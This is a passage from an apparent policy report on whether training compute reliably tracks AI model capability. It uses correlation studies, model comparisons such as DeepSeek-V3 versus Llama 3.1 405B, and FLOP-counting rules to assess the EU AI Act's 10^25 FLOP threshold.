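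Within a family, this general score rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), though a family often has only three to five models, and a line fits so few points easily. The lines differed between families because some developers got more capability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore compared models from different families by general score instead of compute, whereas a legal threshold applies one compute figure to every family.

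*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared compute directly with other predictors. The study fitted curves to the older models in a set of 38 and tested how well the curves predicted the newer models' scores on six benchmarks.

| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General score from the other benchmarks | 7 |
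| Users' ratings in a public comparison of chatbots | 8 |
| Training compute | 10 |
| Release date | 15 |

Compute predicted benchmark scores better than release date did here, and a general test score predicted them better than compute did. For forecasts of only the best models of each period, release date did better than compute. When these forecasts predicted the general score first and then used it to predict the benchmark, the error was about 8 points starting from release date and about 10 starting from compute. There were few such models, so the difference may be due to chance.

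They then forecast results for agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. Here they stopped using training compute as a predictor, because developers of most frontier models no longer publish it. Their work also shows how much a score can change after training. Without any change in its training compute, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of software repair problems with a simple set of tools and 62% with the best public set-up.

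### Newer data on hundreds of models

Epoch has since compared training compute with scores on harder tests. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above that level, scores rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On a set of competition mathematics problems, scores rose about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

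A single test stops being informative once models can answer nearly everything on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests, and Epoch AI now reports it for 264 models using 59 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, chosen to best reproduce the known scores. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

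On this scale, capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers measured the slope within three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so with unchanged methods a tenfold increase equals a bit more than a third of that gap. The slope is uncertain because each family had only four models and the results differed, with 0.28 in one family and 0.46 in another.

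In the largest of these studies, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They regressed the scores on compute, release period and developer, and attributed the unexplained variation to features of individual models. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, while features of individual models accounted for 47%, the largest share.

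They also conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This figure comes from breaking down the scores of two top models, Llama 2 70B from the start of the period and GPT-4.5 from the end. By their estimates, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute, a gap large enough to outweigh every other factor. The figure doesn't show that compute can rank this year's leading models, which differ far less in size.

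The study excludes reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Part of their ability comes from extra rounds of training and from computation during use. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter write in a joint article that the compute of the main training run was a reasonable proxy when the EU drafted its AI Act, but has become steadily less reliable since. The statistics for 2022 to early 2025 may therefore overstate how well compute predicts capability now.

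### The models with no compute figure

A correlation between training compute and capability can include only models with estimates of both. Epoch AI's table of GPQA results includes 19 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini models from June 2023 to October 2024, but gives a compute estimate for only one, GPT-4. That estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 could be on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

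Secrecy about training compute has continued. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues filled some gaps with estimates from a website, including one of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times the Grok 4 figure. At least one of these accounts of the frontier is badly wrong. Mertens and colleagues say their figures for closed models are very uncertain, but when they left out the models that relied on those figures, compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier.

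Denain's trends leave out many of the top scorers, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch has no compute estimate for them. According to Epoch AI, o1 scored 20 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time. At 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to nearly 50 times as much. If o1 used that much more compute than Phi-4, it would lie near the trend and adding it would strengthen the correlation, but if it used about the same amount and owed its score to better training methods, adding it would weaken the correlation. Without compute estimates, it is unclear whether leaving out such models overstates or understates the correlation.

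Researchers may also exclude models on purpose. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch's team dropped distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, before estimating progress in algorithms. This makes sense when the aim is to learn how much capability the compute in one training run produces. But a regulator has to classify distilled models too, and they are the models most likely to be more capable than their compute suggests.

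Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could infer a model's training compute from its benchmark results to catch developers who fail to report a large training run. That may work as a check, but if a database included compute estimates made this way, the correlation between compute and benchmark scores would be partly circular, because some of the compute figures would have been derived from the scores.

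### Why a strong overall correlation says little near the threshold

Household income predicts consumption well in a sample that ranges from farm labourers to bankers. Among households that earn between $29,000 and $31,000, it predicts almost nothing, because their incomes are nearly the same and their consumption differs for other reasons. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. The relation between income and consumption is the same in both samples, but it is harder to detect in the second because incomes vary so little.

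The effect is easy to calculate if capability follows a straight line:

capability = *a* + *b* × log10(compute) + error

Here *b* is the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and the error has a standard deviation of *s*. Let σ be the standard deviation of log10(compute) among the models in the sample. The correlation between compute and capability is then

*r* = σ / √(σ² + (*s*/*b*)²).

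The ratio *s*/*b* expresses the scatter in orders of magnitude of compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the ten main developers and after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That is a difference of 1.61 orders of magnitude. These percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so *s*/*b* is about 0.63. A model one standard deviation better than expected therefore performs as if its developer had used about four times as much compute.

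If a sample of models covers a millionfold range of training compute (σ = 1.5, where σ is the standard deviation of log10 compute), the correlation between compute and capability is 0.92, and compute explains 85% of the variation in capability. If most of the models are instead within a factor of 2.5 of a threshold (σ = 0.2), the correlation falls to 0.30 and compute explains 9% of the variation.

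Epoch's GPQA table shows a similar pattern. The first 15 models in alphabetical order with both a score and a compute figure span a factor of about 90 in training compute, and the correlation between compute and score is about 0.5. Among the 11 trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, it is about 0.2, and it turns negative without Llama 3.1-405B. This sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but it shows how much a correlation around 10^25 FLOP can depend on one model.

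A lawmaker who reads that compute strongly predicts capability should therefore ask what range of models the claim covers. Compute separates a student project from a leading company's best model very well, but few people need a threshold to tell those apart.

### How often a smaller model keeps up

The same straight line gives the chance that a threshold misses a capable model. Take a model whose compute is *d* orders of magnitude below the threshold. Its expected capability is lower than that of a model at the threshold by *b* × *d*. To make up the difference, its error has to be at least that large, which happens with probability

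1 − Φ(*bd*/*s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. If *bd* equals *s*, the probability is 16%. With *s*/*b* at 0.63, this happens at about a quarter of the threshold, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the EU's line.

This comparison is between models from the same period. Models from different periods also differ in the methods available to all developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or 0.88 orders of magnitude. For a later model, this amount is subtracted from *d*.

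| Compute of the smaller model | Chance of matching a typical 10^25 model from the same period | Chance that a late-2024 model matches a typical 10^25 model from early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 32% | 82% |
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 21% | 72% |
| 10^24 | 6% | 42% |
| 10^23 | below 0.1% | 4% |

If a threshold is meant to identify models by their capability rank, as in the EU's definition, the middle column applies. Models trained with a tenth of the threshold compute seldom rank high enough to belong above it. The last column applies if the target is a fixed level of capability, and after less than two years the threshold misses a large share of the models that reach that level.

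Even if a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute has only a 6% chance of matching a typical model at the threshold, the threshold can miss many capable models, because small models far outnumber large ones. If 20 models are at the threshold and 200 used a tenth of that compute, about 11 of the 200 will match a typical model at the threshold.

These percentages are rough and could be too high or too low. Some of the 41-fold scatter must come from bad compute estimates rather than real differences in efficiency, so the true chances of a miss would be lower. But the 0.63 excludes lasting differences between developers, and including them for the ten main developers raises the 6% to about 10%. The slope also seems flatter for large models. In the larger half of the main developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.47, against 0.79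 in the full sample. If the scatter in scores is the same for these larger models, the 6% becomes 17%.

The last column is less well supported than the other. In the full sample, all the shared progress appears between the first and second of three periods. Among the main developers' 122 models, the estimated progress is only about a factor of two, and there could easily have been none. A factor of two would lower the 42% in the table to about 14%.

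### From general to dangerous capability

A model with a high general score might still be poor at the things lawmakers fear. The best evidence on this concerns autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their general capability score to predict the logarithm of this time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest.

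Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median of 62%. Results on the software repair problems predicted METR's times less well than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. There were few models to compare, but the result suggests that tests that sound alike don't always measure the same skill.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, relates compute directly to autonomy by combining METR's task lengths with Epoch's compute estimates. It finds that task length increases roughly fivefold for a tenfold increase in training compute. The models come from different years, so the fivefold increase includes the effect of better methods as well as more compute.

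Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's success from users' ratings of it as a chatbot. They did the same for AI research engineering, using METR's results for eight models. These curves assume that general capability drives the specific skill. They checked their method on older models with ordinary knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so the check provides little evidence about how well the method predicts hacking ability. None of the agent tests in either study covers biology or chemistry, although help with biological or chemical weapons is among the first dangers that California's statute names.

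The evidence for this link is thin, but it suggests a strong though imperfect connection. If compute affects autonomy only through general capability, the correlation between compute and autonomy is the product of the correlations for the two links. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, so over a millionfold range of compute the combined correlation would be 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Near a threshold, it would be at most 0.30 × 0.92, or about 0.28.

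Narrow skills probably depend less on compute than general ones, because a developer can train for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude models did better on programming, and worse on a test with images, than their general scores predicted, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. With that wider gap, the formula gives a model a 13% chance of making up a tenfold deficit in compute, up from 6%. Dangerous skills could track compute even less closely. Leaving virology papers out of the training text, or adding thousands of worked examples of breaking into networks, would change what a model can do without noticeably changing its compute.

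## Records of individual models: how compute is counted and where it misleads

A regulator applies a threshold to one model at a time, using a figure that the developer usually supplies. That figure can be wrong, and even a correct one can mislead, because two developers can get very different models from the same number of operations.

### Two ways to count operations

The first method starts from the model's design. To predict one token, a language model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the result takes about four more, in a step that works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of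 Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives the same figure.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but doesn't use them all at once. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks ("experts") and leaves the rest idle. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

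6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is therefore a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, wrongly putting it above Llama. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does the same.

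The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the formula does.

The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for another chip to finish, and Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilization, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days but had to guess the utilization could estimate anything from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25. The peak speed also depends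 on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so using the wrong peak can double or halve the estimate.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size matters little for a model at four times the threshold or a third of it, but it can change whether a model near the threshold is counted as above or below it.

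The gap can be much wider for small models. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission estimates the compute of eight unnamed models. One has a billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which matches Meta's description of Llama 3.2 1B. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. *UberWeb* uses the first method and gets 5.4 × 10^22 for Llama 3.2 1B. If these are the same model, the estimates differ by a factor of 12 and fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the Commission's guide value for a general-purpose model. The assumed utilization may be too high for such a small model, or the chip-hours may include work that the formula ignores.

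Providers may use either method, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have followed the guidelines. The tolerance can affect the classification only for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. The Commission also expects providers to forecast their compute before the main training run begins and then to track what they use.

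### What counts as training

The Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative" compute used in training, so someone has to decide which computations count. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to work out each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

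The European Commission tells providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then lists exceptions.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
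| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs this model learns from | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

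Synthetic data is text that another model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out of the total, since developers can reuse it for other models and auditors can hardly tell which model wrote it, but they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists it for inclusion. A developer who buys the text from another company may not know how much compute that company's model used, so this part of the total can be a guess.

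The Commission excludes discarded runs for a different reason, which is that they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations on experiments, discovers a better training method, and applies it in a final run of 5 × 10^24 operations. Only the final run counts, although the experiments are why the model is good. Counting the experiments would also require deciding how to divide their compute among all the later models that benefit.

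In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. The Commission's list doesn't mention these attempts, but its general rule seems to cover them. Erben and colleagues would count them because they depend on the state of the model being trained.

Reasonable people can also disagree about how to count compute for combined models. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 operations, the Commission would add up their compute and count 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models rarely adds as much capability as the sum suggests. They warn that any definition gives developers some reason to arrange their work so that less compute counts.

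### Modified models

Companies often take somebody else's model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the further training used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guide becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. When the original developer does the further training, it is still the same model and the compute is added to its total.

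The Commission chose a relative figure because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. But a third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a company could use more compute than the EU threshold to modify it and remain below the guide value. A developer who used the same amount to train a new model would have to notify the Commission.

A model's capability can change a great deal with further training that uses much less than a third of the original compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, using about a fifth of the compute that had gone into the base. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. Another company that modified DeepSeek's base model this way would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The threshold is only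 indicative, so the Commission could still call the change significant, but it would need evidence other than compute to detect it.

The choice of threshold is partly a matter of judgement. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 draft, proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model. Three months later the Commission published a figure of 10^23, because it had decided that several of the models behind the first figure were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent those the Act should cover.

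### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 at release

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before DeepSeek-V3. In the table, the scores for Llama and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The DeepSeek-V3 scores come from DeepSeek's own tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
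| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 73.3 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 51.1 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama on the first test and beat it on the other two with less than a tenth of the training compute. Developers' own tests are not perfectly comparable, since small differences in how they phrase the questions can move a score by a few points, but the eight-point gap on GPQA is harder to explain by phrasing.

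Ranking by compute clearly put these two models in the wrong order. It is less clear whether the EU's threshold also misclassified DeepSeek-V3, because the Act targets models that match the most advanced ones of their day. If the comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it seems the threshold should have caught DeepSeek-V3. But by December 2024 OpenAI had released o1, which could score 77% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that test. DeepSeek-V3 scored 18 points lower, so by that comparison leaving it out looks correct.

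DeepSeek's next model, R1, released in January 2025, is a better candidate for an exclusion error. By DeepSeek's own measurements, it came close to o1 on mathematics and science. If its reasoning training took about a fifth as much compute as V3's main run, its total was about 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If the threshold is meant to capture models above a fixed level of capability, and Llama 3.1 405B should be among them, then V3 is an exclusion error too.

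The comparison is partly hypothetical because the EU's duties for these models did not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A lower threshold would have caught both DeepSeek models, but also more small models. At 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have caught Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can instead designate a model below the threshold. A provider's systemic-risk duties start as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but for a designated model they start when the Commission informs the provider. DeepSeek published the parameters of both models, so a designation some months after release could have bound DeepSeek but not recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

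More recent figures exist mainly for small models, and they show a similar reversal at the lower European guide value of 10^23 FLOP. *UberWeb* gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for a new model with 8 billion parameters and 1.9 × 10^23 for LFM-2.5, which has 1.2 billion. Only the smaller model exceeds the guide value. It took four times as much compute because its developer trained it on 28 times as much text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions if a model is clearly more or less general than its compute suggests.

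### Better data and better architecture

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design explains part of its advantage over Llama. The model can store knowledge in 671 billion parameters while using only 37 billion at each step. Meta's team chose a dense design instead, in which every parameter is active, because they expected training to be more stable. They attribute most of Llama 3's improvement over earlier versions to more training and to better and more varied data.

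*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an experiment that suggests how much the choice of training data can matter. Adding small amounts of high-quality mathematical text at the end of training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24% on a set of school-level word problems and by 6.4% on a harder set. The improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model, which the team took as a sign that the large model could already reason well. Erben and colleagues cite a similar result for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose score on school-level problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training.

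These gains are partly narrow. Erben and colleagues note that small models trained this way seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to miss a model that is strong in one subject than one that matches the leading models in all of them. A model that specialises in a hazardous subject could still be dangerous.

If every developer adopts the same efficiency improvements, a regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. That doesn't help when one developer has a method that others lack, because a threshold low enough to cover that developer's models will also cover many ordinary models from everyone else.

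### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model is given only the word that came next at each position in a text. In distillation, a smaller "student" model is also given the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigned to all the possible next words. If the next word is "sofa", these probabilities can show that "couch" was almost as likely and "giraffe" extremely unlikely. The student gets much more information per word, so it learns more from each operation of its own training.

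Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta later distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers have a commercial reason to distill models, since smaller ones are faster and cost less to run.

The compute total for a distilled model depends heavily on what the regulator includes. Suppose a student model with 40 billion parameters learns from a teacher model with 400 billion, and both process 15 trillion tokens. The teacher is already trained and only makes predictions for the student, which takes about two operations per parameter per token.

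| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The first total is below the EU's threshold and the other two are above it. The European Commission excludes the third item. It doesn't mention the second by name, but its general rule appears to cover it, and Erben and colleagues recommend including it. In this example, counting the teacher's predictions would be enough to put the student above the threshold. If the student learned from a tenth as much text, the same rule would give only 1.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

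Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would reduce exclusion errors but produce absurd results. A tiny model that had learned a little from a very large one would have a total above 10^25, as would every other student of the same teacher. Leaving out the teacher's compute is reasonable if the teacher is above the threshold and its developer has tested it, since the student is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that the teacher lacks. The student may still need separate attention, for example if its developer lets anyone download it while keeping the teacher private.

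### Reasoning training

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. Epoch believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 at its highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

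Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's main run, and argues that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used that compute to extend the main run instead. A rough check supports this. Across models, GPQA scores rise by about 12 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so 10% more compute should add about half a point. The actual difference was 29 points, which would take roughly 260 times as much compute at the same rate.

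The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o or said how much compute it used. o1 also spends more time on each question, so the 29 points reflect both the training and the extra thinking. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented and supports the same conclusion.

The EU already counts reasoning training, but this does not solve the problem. Adding 10% to a model's compute changes its classification only if the model was already within about 10% of the threshold, and R1 stayed far below it even with a fifth more compute. A compute total also gives each operation the same weight, although an operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on ordinary training. A regulator could give reasoning training a higher weight, but would need to know how much each kind of training contributes, which Epoch AI says researchers understand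 poorly.

Some later training uses so little compute that no weighting would make it noticeable in a model's total. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI used pairs of better and worse answers to improve Tülu 405B, a model it had built on Llama. This raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10^20 operations, or 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training.

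Reasoning training can also reverse the usual order among the largest models, so that the more capable model is the one trained with less compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released half a year earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI got better returns from additional training of a smaller model than from another very large main run. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary, since a developer can later apply the same methods to a larger model.

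The reversal probably made no difference under the EU's threshold, because both models were very likely above 10^25. It would matter for a rule that picked out only the few largest models of each year. The main defence of compute as a first filter is that a threshold doesn't have to rank the leading models correctly, as long as they all exceed it. Epoch AI accepts this argument but warns that it weakens as the operations that regulators count account for less of a model's capability.

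### Computation at the time of use

Using a model also takes computation, about two operations per active parameter for each token, but does not change its training compute. A model with 37 billion active parameters performs about 3.7 × 10^13 operations to produce a 500-token answer. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 40 times as large.

Computation during use can also improve results by letting a model attempt a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and the user can check whether a solution works. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Many tasks in programming and computer security have solutions that are easy to check. For example, a user can see whether a program written to break into a system gets in. Repeated attempts help much less with an essay or a plan for a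 laboratory experiment, because checking each answer takes a person's time.

Tools have a similar effect, improving results through the product around the model. Epoch AI mentions Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude models access to a programmer's files and other software, and a version of OpenAI's o3 that did much better on a test when it could use tools.

Erben and colleagues would exclude computation done when a model is used from a training threshold, because the user, not the developer, often decides how much is done. They would count computation from the same techniques if a developer used them during training. This rule is coherent, but it means that the same model can have very different capabilities for two users while its legal status stays the same. A regulator who designates a model below the threshold, or a developer who tests one above it, can account for this by testing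 the model with tools and ample computation.

### Models above the line with modest capability

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, shows the opposite error. It has 340 billion parameters, all active, and NVIDIA trained it on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly three times the compute used for Llama 3.1 70B, which is below the EU's threshold. Yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports scores for both models on ten tests, and Llama 3.1 70B did better on nine of them.

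| Test | Nemotron-4 340B (above the EU line) | Llama 3.1 70B (below it) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 62.7 | 66.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 41.1 | 68.0 |
| BFCL (use of tools) | 86.5 | 84.8 |

Meta published this comparison of its own model with a competitor's, and the test conditions were not always the same for both. The compute figure for Llama 3.1 70B also leaves out the contribution of the 405-billion-parameter model, which Meta used to improve the smaller models after their main training.

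A provider in NVIDIA's position can argue that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and the duties apply while the European Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the classification concerns what the model could do without them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, although it can reverse the decision if the facts change. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold when judging whether the model is among the most advanced, so the compute that caused a very large but mediocre model to be misclassified also weakens the provider's case for an exemption.

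The other remedy is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, partly because the current threshold covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. The change would exclude Nemotron-4 340B, but also Llama 3.1 405B, and it would leave DeepSeek's models even further below the threshold. No single compute threshold would separate the higher-scoring models in this group from the lower-scoring ones.

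### Why striking cases do not give an error rate

Calculating an exclusion error requires knowing how many true targets the threshold caught as well as how many it missed. Suppose people have found ten dangerous models below a threshold. If 90 other dangerous models were above it, the exclusion error is 10%. If only ten were above it, the error is 50%. There may also be dangerous models below the threshold that nobody has noticed.

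People also choose these cases because they are surprising, and rarely write about small models that perform as expected. Given the scatter that Mertens and colleagues found between models, a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute would have roughly a one in twenty chance of matching a typical model from the same period with Llama 3.1 405B's compute. With hundreds of models to compare, some pairs like this will turn up even if compute is a good guide on average.

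The available records are also a selective sample. Companies such as OpenAI keep their compute figures secret, so the best-documented mistakes come from developers who share their models openly. The threshold may work better or worse for models from more secretive developers.

Llama 3.1 70B's lead over Nemotron on mathematics problems doesn't show which model would give more help to someone building a weapon. Evaluators would need to test both models for dangerous capabilities, under the same conditions and with the same tools, before calling either one misclassified in the sense that worries lawmakers.

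## Trends and forecasts: how a fixed compute threshold drifts

Comparing models from different years shows which way the threshold's errors are moving, although records of individual models can't give an error rate. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and two trends have since made it less accurate in opposite ways. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so models that would once have exceeded the threshold now fall below it. The largest training runs also keep growing, so more models exceed the threshold without being close to the most advanced.

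### Two drifts in opposite directions

Suppose a certain level of capability takes 10^25 FLOP to reach in the first year, and algorithmic efficiency then improves threefold a year. After three years, the same level takes 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes 10^25 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. To keep covering models at that level, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to reach it.

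Growth in the largest training runs has the opposite effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest run of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the EU's threshold. By September 2025 the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. The growth was sudden, since the largest 2024 model in Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-4o, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra.

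Over longer periods, the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, a threshold that started at 10^25 would have to rise to about 9 × 10^26 after three years to stay at the same fraction of the largest run's compute. With efficiency improving threefold a year, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering models of the same capability. These two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,500, and a threshold set between them would serve neither purpose.

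### How researchers estimate efficiency

If one developer needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2022, and another reached the same score with 10^23 in 2024, the compute required fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Such directly comparable pairs are rare, so researchers fit a curve to data from many models and calculate the rate from the curve.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied how fast the compute needed to reach a given prediction error, or loss, is falling. They added the date to the scaling law for loss, so that each parameter and each token of training text counts for more in later years. They estimated a gain of about 3× a year, which means the compute needed halves roughly every seven or eight months. Mertens and colleagues estimated a similar annual rate across all developers (7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024), but only about 1.5×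 a year for the ten main developers.

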